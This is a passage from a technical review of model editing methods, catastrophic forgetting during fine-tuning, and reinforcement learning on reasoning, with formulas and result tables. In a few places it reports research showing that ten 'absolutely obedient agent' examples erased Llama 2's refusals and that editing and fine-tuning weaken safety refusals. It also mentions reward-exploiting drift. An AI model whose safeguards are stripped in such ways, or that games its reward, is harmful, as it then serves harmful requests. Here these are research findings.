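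It minimises the total squared error on the new facts plus the total squared shift for the sampled keys. In the three-key example, with $k_3$ as the only sampled key, it gives the last row of this table:

| Procedure | Rise for $k_1$ (target 1) | Rise for $k_2$ (target 1) | Rise for $k_3$ (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One edit after the other | 1.24 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Both together, ignoring $k_3$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
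| Both together, counting $k_3$ | 1.12 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

MEMIT also spreads its changes over several layers, typically layers 4 to 8 in Llama 3 8B. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hierarchical Orthogonal Residual Spread for Precise Massive Editing in Large Language Models* that, at each layer, MEMIT divides the remaining gap by the number of layers left. If the gap is 10 and there are five layers, the first closes 10 ÷ 5 = 2, the second closes 8 ÷ 4 = 2, and so on. Five small changes should do less harm than one large one if damage grows with the square of a change's size.

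But running MEMIT repeatedly brings back the old problem, because nothing in its formula protects facts edited in earlier runs. In the comparison where ROME failed at the very start, Liu and colleagues made 5,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. Most of the methods, including MEMIT, collapsed well before 3,000 edits. Each drop in performance came with an abrupt change in how evenly the directions of the layer's weights were spread.

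### AlphaEdit's projection

AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues published in 2025, tries to rule out damage to stored knowledge instead of merely limiting it. It starts from a sample of keys, $K_0$, taken from about 100,000 passages of Wikipedia, and works out which directions those keys use:

$$K_0K_0^{\top} = U\Sigma U^{\top}$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue on the diagonal of $\Sigma$ shows how heavily the sample uses the corresponding direction. AlphaEdit collects the unused directions, whose eigenvalues are zero, in a matrix $U_0$ and forms the projection $P = U_0U_0^{\top}$. Multiplying an update by $P$ removes every part of it that lies along a used direction.

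If $u$ is a direction with an eigenvalue of zero, then

$$0 = u^{\top}K_0K_0^{\top}u = \lVert K_0^{\top}u\rVert^2$$

so $u$ is at right angles to every key in the sample. It follows that $PK_0 = 0$, and the outputs for the sample stay fixed however large the update is:

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 + \Delta PK_0 = WK_0$$

This guarantee doesn't cover knowledge outside the sample. Suppose a layer has three dimensions and the sample contains only the keys (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so only the third direction is free. To raise the answer for (0.6, 0, 0.8) by one unit, the projected update has to be (0, 0, 1.25). The two sampled answers don't change, but the answer for an unsampled key at (0, 0.6, 0.8) also rises by one unit. The simplest edit without projection would have raised it by only 0.64. With projection, a key such as (0.6, 0.8, 0) can't be edited at all, because it lies entirely within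 the used directions.

A large sample of text uses every direction at least slightly, which would leave nothing to edit. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as unused if its eigenvalue is below a threshold $\tau$. The guarantee then becomes approximate even for the sample:

$$\lVert \Delta PK_0\rVert^2 \le \tau\,\lVert \Delta P\rVert^2$$

So the size of the update matters after all. AlphaEdit chooses the update that minimises

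$$\lVert (W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta PK_p\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert \Delta P\rVert^2$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits. The first term fits the new facts, the second discourages changes to earlier ones, and the third keeps the update small.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, tested which part of AlphaEdit protects the model from damage. At the usual threshold, the projection removed only a few dozen of the layer's thousands of directions, and switching off the projection alone hardly changed the scores. Changing $\lambda$, which sets the penalty on large updates, had a much larger effect. With $\lambda$ at 0.00001, each batch needed a bigger update than the last, until the updates had grown by many orders of magnitude and performance collapsed. With $\lambda$ at 0.001 or more, the updates stayed bounded. Lowering the threshold to make the projection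 stricter protected other facts better but made many more edits fail. Most of AlphaEdit's stability therefore seems to come from the penalty on large updates, not from the projection that gives the method its guarantee.

Their own method, FisherEdit, drops the projection and penalises changes to more important weights more heavily. It estimates importance (Fisher information) from squared gradients on 1,000 exam questions. On CounterFact with Llama 3 8B, its average score for edit success, paraphrases and similar subjects was 88.8, compared with 87.7 for AlphaEdit. When every weight was given the same importance, the score was again 87.7. AlphaEdit reached 88.5 with a better choice of $\lambda$, so knowing which weights matter helped only a little on this test.

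With FisherEdit, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose less than 3 per cent, from 10.826 after 200 edits to 11.110 after 1,000. This comparison leaves out any harm from the first 200 edits. The team made the edits in batches of 100, so 1,000 edits meant only about ten updates to the weights.

### Each new method outlasts the last

Several other recent papers report that older methods fail and a new one keeps working. In *ManiEdit*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited long passages of text instead of short facts. Their method, also called ManiEdit, penalizes changes along directions that ordinary text uses heavily, and uses a projection to steer each update away from the keys of earlier edits. The typical update's combined effect on the earlier keys was nine times its effect on its own keys without the projection, and 0.3 times with it.

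*Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes LKS, a program that edits a model's knowledge without changing its weights. When the prompt names an edited subject, LKS replaces the model's internal state for that subject with one generated by a small separate network. The researchers compared LKS with methods that wrote up to 10,000 facts into the weights at once.

| New method | Test | Older methods | New method's result |
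|---|---|---|---|
| LKS | 10,000 facts at once, Llama 2 7B; share of edits that worked | MEMIT 38%, AlphaEdit 12% | 98% |
| MOSE | 4,000 facts one at a time, Llama 3 8B; share of edits that worked | ROME and MEMIT 0%, RECT 57%, AlphaEdit 90% | 99% |
| ManiEdit | 500 passages one at a time, Qwen2.5 7B; accuracy on three language tasks | AnyEdit and RECT near zero after 100 edits, MOSE near zero by 500 | Within 1 to 2% of the original |
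| FisherEdit | 975 facts in batches of 100, Llama 3 8B; share of edits where the new answer was likelier than the old | MEMIT 48%, AlphaEdit 99.8% | 99.9% |

MOSE appears in the table both as a near-perfect method and as a failed one. The two papers tested different models and different edits, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. A passage also takes more keys to store than a fact, and the 500 passages in one of the ManiEdit experiments needed 1,427. But someone who read only one of the papers would get a very different idea of how many edits MOSE can handle from someone who read only the other.

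Two of the three tasks with zero scores in the ManiEdit test ask for a yes-or-no judgement and the third for a positive or negative one, so guessing would score around 50 per cent. A model that scores zero has most likely stopped giving usable answers. That is severe damage, but the score is weak evidence of what the model still knows. ManiEdit did less well on some other tasks, with accuracy falling from 70.4 to 64.9 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and from 82.8 to 77.4 per cent on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

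LKS has the clearest evidence of unintended damage from AlphaEdit. When AlphaEdit wrote 1,000 facts at once into Llama 2 7B, it made 94 per cent of the intended changes, but other facts about the edited subjects stayed the same only 35 per cent of the time. At 10,000 facts, they stayed the same only 2 per cent of the time, and even after a single edit the figure was only 74 per cent. Writing thousands of facts with AlphaEdit or MEMIT also substantially damaged the model's performance on mathematics, sentiment analysis and logical inference.

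Researchers choose how many edits to make, what kind to make, which tasks to test and which other methods to compare. Gu and colleagues compared their method, HORSE, with others over 8,000 edits but left out AlphaEdit, saying it was not designed for that many edits. They tested general ability partly with MMLU, on which their unedited Llama 2 model scored 13.9 per cent, well below the roughly 25 per cent expected from guessing. The score rose to 21.8 per cent after MEMIT's edits, so the test was unlikely to reveal damage.

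Settings also matter. AlphaEdit either collapses or works almost perfectly depending on $\lambda$, so researchers can unintentionally make a rival method look hopeless by using a setting that suits other models or other edits. It would be unfair to attribute the whole pattern to salesmanship, because some of these researchers have been reporting the failures of their own earlier work. Jia-Chen Gu, for example, co-wrote the papers on RECT, PRUNE (another method for long series), SPHERE (the method from the 5,000-edit comparison) and MOSE.

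### Independent tests

The best independent evidence concerns AlphaEdit and comes from Suresh and Hariharan (2026), who had no rival method to promote. For *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, they ran the original code on the three models that Fang and colleagues had used, making 2,000 edits to each in batches of 100. They got nearly the same scores for edit success, paraphrases and other facts, but couldn't reproduce the published scores for the consistency of the models' longer answers. On Llama 3 8B, for example, they measured 3.4 instead of the published 32.4, and they couldn't find the reason for the difference.

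Judging by their figures, AlphaEdit's projection seems to protect distant knowledge much better than knowledge close to an edit. On CounterFact, 99 per cent of the edits to Llama 3 8B succeeded. But on questions about similar subjects, the share for which the model rated the true answer more probable than the edit's false one fell from 89.5 to 69.0 per cent. In GPT-J, it fell from 83.4 to 75.7 per cent. The score did not fall on ZsRE, another set of questions, which tests less closely related facts.

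They then extended the series to 10,000 edits, testing after every 1,000. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits, the longest series in the original paper, and deteriorated after about 5,000. Long series also harmed reading comprehension, common sense and refusals of unsafe requests, at least in models that were initially good at these. A team that edits facts therefore has to test safety behaviour too, even if none of the edits concern safety.

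AlphaEdit's advantage carried over unevenly to five smaller, mostly newer models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5, Phi-3 and Gemma 2 families. Suresh and Hariharan attribute this to assumptions about a model's design. Phi-3, for instance, merges grids of weights that the older models keep separate. In Llama 3.2 1B, 2,000 edits lowered the score for similar subjects from 85.1 to 60.0 per cent.

These tests cover one method, short facts and models with at most 8 billion weights. *The Mirage of Model Editing* covers more methods but stops at 1,000 edits. ManiEdit and FisherEdit are only a few months old, and the evidence for them so far comes from the people who developed them. An engineer using either method would benefit from saving the weights before each batch and comparing old and new answers question by question afterwards, because a series that has gone well for 3,000 edits can still fail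 by 5,000.

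## Fine-tuning on new material

Developers teach a model Korean, or how to answer medical exam questions, by fine-tuning it on examples rather than editing individual facts. How much the model forgets depends on the new data, its pretraining and the fine-tuning settings.

### How much models lose

Language models usually lose less of what they have learned than the small networks of 1989, which lost nearly everything, but the losses in early tests were still large. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, trained models with 1 to 7 billion weights on five writing tasks in turn, such as simplifying a text and writing a headline. LLaMA-7B's score on MMLU fell from 37.3 to 24.1 per cent, about what guessing would give. Alpaca, a version of the same model already trained on 52,000 varied instructions, fell less, from 39.3 to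 29.9 per cent.

Those models were weak to begin with, and Harmon and colleagues later found mostly low to moderate losses in models that developers had released. But severe losses still occur. When Abro and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on medical exam questions, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, fell from 93.0 to 1.1 per cent. Some of this drop, as with others like it, may come from a change in how the model presents its answers.

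### When more pretraining makes a model fragile

Pretraining a model for longer can make it perform worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) called this "catastrophic overtraining" in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They compared copies of OLMo-1B saved at different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the later copies were always better. After fine-tuning on instructions, the copy that had seen 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 per cent worse at following instructions than the copy that had seen 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent worse on several general tests. The 3-trillion-token copy was roughly as good as one that had seen half as many tokens.

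To find the cause, they pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise raised perplexity more in models that had been pretrained longer, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Extra pretraining improves a model but also makes it more fragile, and past some point the added fragility outweighs the improvement.

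They derived the same result for a simplified network that learns features one at a time, strongest first. Suppose the next feature has a strength of 1. Until the network learns it, its strength in the network is zero, which adds 1² = 1 to the pretraining loss, and fine-tuning leaves that strength at zero. Learning the feature removes this loss but also allows fine-tuning to change the feature's strength. If the new task raises it to 3, the pretraining loss rises by (3 − 1)² = 4. The network would have kept more of its old performance if pretraining had stopped one feature earlier.

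Rofin and colleagues attribute more of the forgetting to the pretraining learning rate. With plain gradient steps at a constant learning rate $\eta$, the steepest curvature of the loss tends to rise to about $2/\eta$ and stay near there, because steps in a steeper valley would overshoot. Lowering $\eta$ to a tenth of its value raises that limit tenfold. SmolLM3-3B is a useful test because its developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. Its estimated curvature stayed level until then and rose sharply afterwards, as did the amount it forgot when fine-tuned.

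The timing is suggestive, but Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is partly correlational. The drop in learning rate probably isn't the whole explanation, because in Springer and colleagues' small models the learning rate fell to zero in every run, short or long, and longer pretraining still made the models more fragile. The last saved copy of a model may therefore not be the best one to fine-tune.

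### Words the new data rarely use

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, looked for the weights responsible for forgetting by freezing one group at a time. If a model forgets less when a group stays fixed, changes to that group must have caused some of the forgetting. They trained six models on Korean text and measured the rise in loss on English text and code. In five of the six, freezing part of the output embeddings prevented 31 to 51 per cent of the forgetting without harming the learning of Korean. Freezing the same number of weights in the models' layers prevented 0.4 to 12 per cent. (The sixth, the smallest, collapsed altogether at the learning rate they used.)

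The output embeddings are the model's last grid of weights, with one row for each token in its vocabulary. The dot product of a row with the final internal state, $h$, gives that token's score, and the model turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient for the row of token $t$ is

$$(p_t - y_t)\,h$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave the token, and $y_t$ is 1 if it was the right one and 0 otherwise. Whenever the token appears in the text, a gradient step pulls its row towards $h$. At every other position, the step pushes the row slightly away. In Korean text, the row for an English word such as "although" gets a very large number of small pushes and hardly any pulls.

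These pushes would do little harm if they stayed small. But developers usually train with Adam, a refinement of the basic gradient step that adjusts the step for each weight:

$$\text{step} = \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\hat m$ is a running average of the weight's recent gradients and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is their typical size. If the gradients always have the same sign, the two are about equal in size, so the weight moves by nearly the full learning rate even if the gradients are tiny.

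The constant $\epsilon$ is normally about $10^{-8}$ and only prevents division by zero. Han and colleagues raised it to $10^{-4}$ for the output embeddings alone. A weight with a typical gradient of $3\times10^{-8}$ then moves at 0.03 per cent of the full rate instead of 75 per cent. In seven models with 410 million to 12 billion weights, this removed 39 to 68 per cent of the forgetting, and the models learned Korean at least as well as with the usual $\epsilon$. The benefit was least reliable in the 410-million-weight model, where two of six runs benefited little and learned less Korean.

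The researchers could rank the risk before training by calculating what share of the old text consisted of tokens that were rare in the new data. For the 410-million-weight model, the share was 34 per cent when the new data was mathematical text, 56 per cent when it was code and 63 per cent when it was Korean. Training then raised the loss on other material by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66 respectively.

When the new data were English instructions, which use most of the old vocabulary, freezing the output embeddings hardly reduced forgetting in two of the three models tested. Freezing the MLPs reduced it more but also made the models learn less. So output embeddings seem to be a major site of forgetting only when the new material is in another language or notation.

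### Telling lost from hidden

The retraining test in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* gives the clearest measurement of hidden knowledge. A model trained to answer questions about 100,000 invented people was then trained on 20,000 more. Its accuracy on the old questions fell to about 20 per cent, but after brief retraining on half of them, it answered 96 per cent of the other half correctly, which shows that it had kept nearly all of the knowledge it seemed to have lost.

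The same team trained Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient agent. The share of harmful requests it resisted fell from 100 per cent to zero, then rose to about 99 per cent after training on ten refusals. This recovery is weaker evidence that the original safety training had survived. Refusing is a simple, general behaviour that ten examples might teach afresh, and a model that refused everything would also score perfectly on a test made up only of harmful requests.

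The retraining test works for unrelated facts but has a similar problem with skills. Training a model on half of a set of long division problems could teach it to solve the rest. To control for this, a tester can give the same brief training to a similar model that never had the skill. If the damaged model improves much faster, it has probably kept some of the skill. Changing the prompt takes less work and is worth trying first, since Palit and colleagues cite earlier work in which a different prompt restored abilities that seemed lost. A model that fails all these checks could still have the ability.

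Zheng and colleagues also found that the first 150 steps of training on the new people mostly undid the changes that had taught the model to answer the old questions, and that the lowest layers mattered most. Freezing those layers reduced the collapse, raising final accuracy on the old task from 11 to 44 per cent, while the other methods they tried without old data reached at most 22 per cent. But when Han and colleagues froze the bottom layers while training a model on Korean, it forgot more and learned less, so a method that helps with new facts in a familiar language can evidently fail with a new language.

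### Choosing the learning rate

The learning rate is the easiest setting to change. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B at five learning rates on 1,024 examples of C-STANCE, a task of judging the attitude of Chinese texts, and then tested it on four held-out tasks. Changes are in percentage points, averaged over two runs.

| Learning rate | New task | Held-out tasks, average | Worst held-out task | Earlier correct answers kept |
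|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-7}$ | +12.01 | −0.10 | −0.49 | 97.02% |
| $3\times10^{-7}$ | +3.32 | −0.73 | −2.15 | 94.65% |
| $10^{-6}$ | +10.45 | −1.98 | −9.57 | 89.60% |
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | +9.67 | −3.03 | −19.63 | 82.22% |
| $10^{-5}$ | −2.05 | −28.00 | −63.18 | 32.88% |

Retention fell with each increase in learning rate, and the model learned no more of the new task. The gains on the new task were noisy, especially at $3\times10^{-7}$, where the standard error was 5 points. At $10^{-5}$ the model got worse at everything, including the new task.

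The best learning rate doesn't carry over to other models. In another experiment by Rofin and colleagues, Qwen3-4B gained about 28 points on the same task at a rate of $10^{-5}$ and lost an average of 4.3 points on the held-out tasks. They recommend the smallest learning rate that doesn't reduce performance on the new task, which a developer can find only by measuring performance on both the new and held-out tasks.

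Rofin and colleagues also explain why large steps do more harm even when the final loss on the new task is the same. Doubling a step roughly doubles how far it rotates the model's internal representations, but less than doubles how much it lowers the loss. Suppose a step of size 1 lowers the loss by 1 and rotates the representations by 1 degree, while a step of size 2 lowers the loss by 1.5 and rotates them by 2 degrees. Lowering the loss by 3 then takes either three small steps, which rotate the representations by a total of 3 degrees, or two large steps, which rotate them by 4.

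In Palit and colleagues' experiments with small networks, a higher learning rate made recall of old knowledge drop further, but recall partly recovered once the network had learned the new facts. Some of the knowledge that a low learning rate protects might therefore have returned even at a higher rate.

### A learning rate that follows the loss

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, propose changing the learning rate during the run. Their method, FINCH, rests on a limit to how much a model can forget in one step. If $\eta_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$ and $L_i$ is the loss on the current batch of new examples, then

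$$\text{rise in old loss} \le C_1\,\eta_i\sqrt{L_i} + C_2\,\eta_i^2 L_i$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants that depend on the network. The argument has two parts:

- A gradient step moves the weights by the learning rate times the length of the gradient. In a network with bounded inputs and weights, that distance limits how much the log-probability of any old answer can change.
- The gradient can be long only if the model's probabilities are far from the right ones, and that gap is at most proportional to the square root of the loss.

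FINCH keeps the first term constant by setting

$$\eta_i = \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{L_i}}$$

where $\kappa$ is a number that the developer chooses. If the learning rate is $10^{-5}$ at a loss of 1, it is half that at a loss of 4 and twice that at a loss of 0.25. In practice, the method uses a running average of the loss and caps the learning rate.

Prashant and colleagues compared FINCH with other methods on three tasks: facts about invented authors, chemistry questions and following instructions in Galician. The table gives the results for the invented authors. "Old tests" is the average change, in percentage points, on four general benchmarks.

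| Method | Qwen3-4B, new task | Qwen3-4B, old tests | Llama 3 8B, new task | Llama 3 8B, old tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Small fixed learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |
| Equal penalty on all weight changes | 83.5% | −5.4 | 82.8% | −6.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | 82.0% | −5.3 |
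| Weight averaging | 82.5% | −15.7 | 80.8% | −20.2 |

A small fixed learning rate prevented most of the forgetting but gave up about half of the new learning, unlike in Cho and colleagues' experiment. FINCH avoided that loss of learning. Summed across both models and all three tasks, average scores fell by 61.9 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 3.9 with FINCH, which is the reported 93 per cent cut in forgetting. These are net changes, so the share of correct answers lost may have fallen by less. FINCH also protected some abilities better than others. On the authors task, Qwen3-4B's score on a test of truthfulness fell by 2.6 points instead of 13.9, but its stated confidence still became a much poorer guide to whether it was right.

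The experiments support FINCH better than the theory does. The formula gives only an upper bound on forgetting, and the actual amount may be far lower. It also assumes plain gradient steps, whereas the experiments used a form of Adam, in which the size of a step depends little on the length of the gradient. FINCH may work mainly because it starts slowly. Rofin and colleagues found that most of the difference between high and low learning rates arose early in fine-tuning, and the collapse in the experiment with invented people took only 150 steps.

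### Replaying old examples

Replay mixes old examples into the new training, so each step also accounts for the loss on old tasks. People who fine-tune someone else's model rarely have its original training data. Cho and colleagues therefore had a frozen copy of the original model write questions and answers for four tasks, given a description of each task and optional examples. They compared these generated examples with real ones from the same tasks, and tested the models on four other tasks.

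When Qwen3-4B learned C-STANCE without replay, its average accuracy on the held-out tasks fell by 4.34 points. Replaying one old task reduced the fall only to 3.99 points. When all four old tasks were replayed, held-out accuracy rose by 0.86 points with real examples and by 1.07 with self-generated ones. The gain on C-STANCE was nearly the same in every case. However, the held-out tasks were fairly similar to the replayed ones. Both sets included arithmetic word problems, for example, so the protection may not extend to abilities unlike those replayed.

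Varied replay examples also helped in a second experiment, in which three models learned to answer medical questions. Self-generated examples from all four tasks preserved 3 to 4.4 percentage points more of the earlier correct answers than the better of two sets that each covered half the tasks. This replay lowered scores on the new task by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. When replay could cover only two tasks, the 4-billion-weight model selected them better than chance if it was told what the new task was. It kept 95.7 per cent of its correct answers, compared with 92.9 per cent for a random choice. The two smaller models selected no better than chance.

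Replay costs more when it has to displace new examples. With a fixed budget of 256 examples, Cho and colleagues replaced 59 medical questions with old material:

| Training data | Gain on medical questions | Change on worst held-out task |
|---|---|---|
| 256 new examples | +1.17 | −1.56 |
| 197 new, 59 real old examples | +0.98 | −0.88 |
| 197 new, 59 with self-generated answers | +0.49 | −0.68 |

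Self-generated answers gave the best protection but cut the new learning by more than half. The differences are all around a point or less and come from two runs each, so the exact trade-off between protection and learning is uncertain.

Even a little replay can help, and it combines well with other methods. When Han and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Korean, replaying 1 per cent of old text reduced forgetting by 28 per cent. Their change to the Adam optimiser reduced it by 70 per cent, and the two together reduced it by 80 per cent.

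### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, adds a penalty to the loss for moving weights that mattered for an old task:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

The importance $F_i$ of each weight is its average squared gradient on old examples (the diagonal of the Fisher information), and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty has the same form as the curvature formula for damage, but it uses one number per weight in place of the full table $H_B$, so it ignores how changes to different weights can cancel or reinforce one another.

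The two-weight layer shows how much this can matter. Suppose the old task is to give the right answer for $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The importances are then 0.6² = 0.36 and 0.8² = 0.64. Moving the weights one unit along (0.8, −0.6) doesn't change the answer, while moving them one unit along (0.6, 0.8) raises the old loss by 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 0.23 for the harmless move and 0.27 for the harmful one, so it discourages both almost equally.

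The method also needs old examples to calculate the importances, which is why Han and colleagues left it out of their comparison. The method protects only the abilities that those examples require.

A developer without old data can penalise changes to all weights equally. In Prashant and colleagues' results, this prevented roughly 30 to 45 per cent of the net loss on old tests, with almost no loss of performance on the new task. In Han and colleagues' experiments with Korean, it reduced forgetting only by making the model learn less. Springer and colleagues proved for their simplified networks that a stronger penalty delays the harm from overtraining but makes the network fit the new task less well.

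### Training fewer weights

LoRA leaves each original grid $W$ fixed and trains two thin grids, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin grids are 16 wide, the two thin grids together contain 131,072 weights, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. Biderman and colleagues reported in 2024 that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning.

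Later studies mostly agree that LoRA reduces forgetting, but they differ widely on how much. Prashant and colleagues found that LoRA learned almost as much about the invented authors, while scores on old tests fell by about a quarter less in one model and two-fifths less in the other. Han and colleagues found that it learned 27 per cent less Korean and forgot only 12 per cent less. Most of that small benefit came from leaving the output embeddings fixed, as LoRA usually does. When they trained those too, at the high learning rate that suits LoRA, forgetting rose 23-fold, so which weights stay fixed matters more than how few are trained.

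LoRA can also limit improvement in abilities that the training did not target. When Abro and Tahir fine-tuned two models on seven tasks, ordinary fine-tuning improved many scores on unrelated benchmarks. LoRA avoided most of the damage caused by ordinary fine-tuning but produced only about 5 per cent of those gains.

### Repairing a model afterwards

If the damage is already done, someone who still has the original weights can try to undo part of the change. The simplest method is to average the two models:

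$$W^* = (1-\alpha)\,W_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,W_{\text{FT}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, every weight returns halfway to its old value, whether its change was useful or harmful. Abro and Tahir's method, DG-Hard, tries to separate the useful changes from the harmful ones. It splits the change to each grid into independent directions and measures their strengths. According to Abro and Tahir, the task produces a few strong directions, and random variation between batches of examples produces many weak ones. For a square grid, DG-Hard keeps only directions more than 2.86 times as strong as the median. If the strengths are 10, 6, 1.2, 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, it keeps the first two and removes the rest.

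| Method | Damage repaired | Incidental gains kept | New-task accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | 76% | 56% | 97.5% |
| DG-Hard | 81% | 73% | 97.3% |

Both methods also reversed about nine-tenths of the worst collapse, in which Qwen3.5-4B had almost stopped solving arithmetic problems. DG-Hard restored some safety behaviour too. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on a common-sense task lowered its refusal rate for harmful requests from 88.0 to 75.5 per cent, and DG-Hard raised it back to 84.0. These recoveries don't prove that the abilities were only hidden, because both methods can put back information from the original weights.

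Other evidence on repair conflicts with these results. In Prashant and colleagues' table, weight averaging did far worse on old tests than ordinary fine-tuning. Setting $\alpha = 1$ makes the average identical to the fine-tuned model, so the choice of settings must explain part of the gap. Prashant and colleagues chose settings by performance on the new task alone, which may have favoured a badly damaged model.

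Palit and colleagues restored old facts by removing the strongest direction of each change, which DG-Hard keeps. The two teams may have repaired different kinds of damage. When a model learns a set of similar facts, the strongest direction can contain a shift that hides old answers, and removing it also somewhat reduces recall of the new facts. But when a model learns a broader task, the strongest directions may be mostly useful. Han and colleagues had little success with either sort of selective repair. Editing the output embeddings after training on Korean recovered less than 5 per cent of the forgetting, apparently because some of the changes to those embeddings protected old abilities. An engineer would have to try a repair on a copy of the model and rerun the full set of before-and-after tests.

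### Do larger models forget less?

Luo and colleagues found the opposite in the BLOOMZ family. The 1.1-billion-weight model's MMLU score fell from 27.2 to 23.8 per cent, while the 7.1-billion-weight model's fell from 33.1 to 25.6. But guessing gives 25 per cent, so both models ended near chance and the larger one had started further above it, which makes the comparison weak evidence about which was more fragile.

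In several newer results, larger models fared better. In Cho and colleagues' experiment with replay from all four tasks, Qwen models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights kept 88.7, 93.3 and 96.0 per cent of their earlier correct answers. Part of that difference could come from lucky guesses, which usually make up more of a weaker model's correct answers. Springer and colleagues saw overtraining in the 1-billion-weight OLMo but not in a 7-billion-weight version trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But the larger model was trained on only about a seventh as many tokens per weight, so it might show the same problem with more training.

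Han and colleagues make a similar argument about fine-tuning, that their largest models forgot little because they had received so little new text for their size. After 40 million tokens of Korean, forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on old material, was 0.47 in a model with 1.4 billion weights and 0.10 in one with 12 billion. In longer runs, going from 40 to 160 million tokens raised forgetting from 0.24 to 0.31 in a 6.9-billion-weight model and from 0.04 to 0.08 in the 12-billion-weight one. By then the 6.9-billion-weight model had seen almost as many new tokens per weight as the 1.4-billion-weight model had in the shorter run, but had forgotten about a third less. Its lower learning rate could account for the gap.

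Size was not the only influence on forgetting. OLMo-2-1B, trained at three times the learning rate, forgot more than twice as much as the 1.4-billion-weight model after the same amount of Korean. None of these models has more than 12 billion weights, so extrapolating to much larger ones would be risky. A fair comparison would give each model the same amount of new text per weight, stop when all had learned it equally well, and measure forgetting only on questions that each model could answer reliably before training.

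## Reinforcement learning on reasoning and the abilities that decline

Reinforcement learning on reasoning trains a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. The model learns from its own attempts, so one might expect less collateral damage than from fine-tuning on somebody else's answers, and researchers find this on most standard tests. But they have also reported that reasoning models got worse at following instructions, admitting that a question has no answer, sticking to facts and refusing harmful requests. Some of the best-known evidence for these declines comes from models that learned to reason by supervised fine-tuning, so it is of little use for judging reinforcement learning.

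### The training loop

The checker gives each of the model's attempts at a problem a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then compares the rewards within the group of attempts. In a common version called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), attempt $i$ gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If two of eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. In its simplest form, the loss is

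$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i A_i \ln \pi(y_i) + \beta\,\text{KL}$$

where $\pi(y_i)$ is the model's probability of writing attempt $i$. A gradient step therefore makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from that problem.

The optional KL term penalises distance from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, explain that the penalty stops the model from drifting into gibberish that exploits a flaw in the reward.

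Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already writes occasionally. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, applied it to OLMo-2-1B with eight attempts per step and $\beta$ at 0.01. Starting from the pretrained model, the trained model solved 35 per cent of grade-school problems within two attempts. It solved 69.3 per cent when it had first been trained to copy eight three-line examples, all with wrong sums. Those examples can hardly have taught it anything except how to lay out an answer.

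### Following instructions

In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) added instructions such as "use no commas" or "end with this exact phrase" to 420 maths problems. They then trained four Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with reinforcement learning, rewarding right answers. In a second version of the training, the reward included an extra 0.1 when a model used special markers to separate its reasoning from its answer.

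| Model | Obeyed every instruction: before → after | With marker bonus | Maths score: before → after | With marker bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0% → 9.5% | 11.0% | 1.2% → 14.6% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% → 10.5% | 14.5% | 13.6% → 28.4% | 24.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3% → 8.3% | 7.6% | 18.9% → 24.9% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8% → 7.9% | 7.9% | 20.7% → 32.6% | 32.7% |

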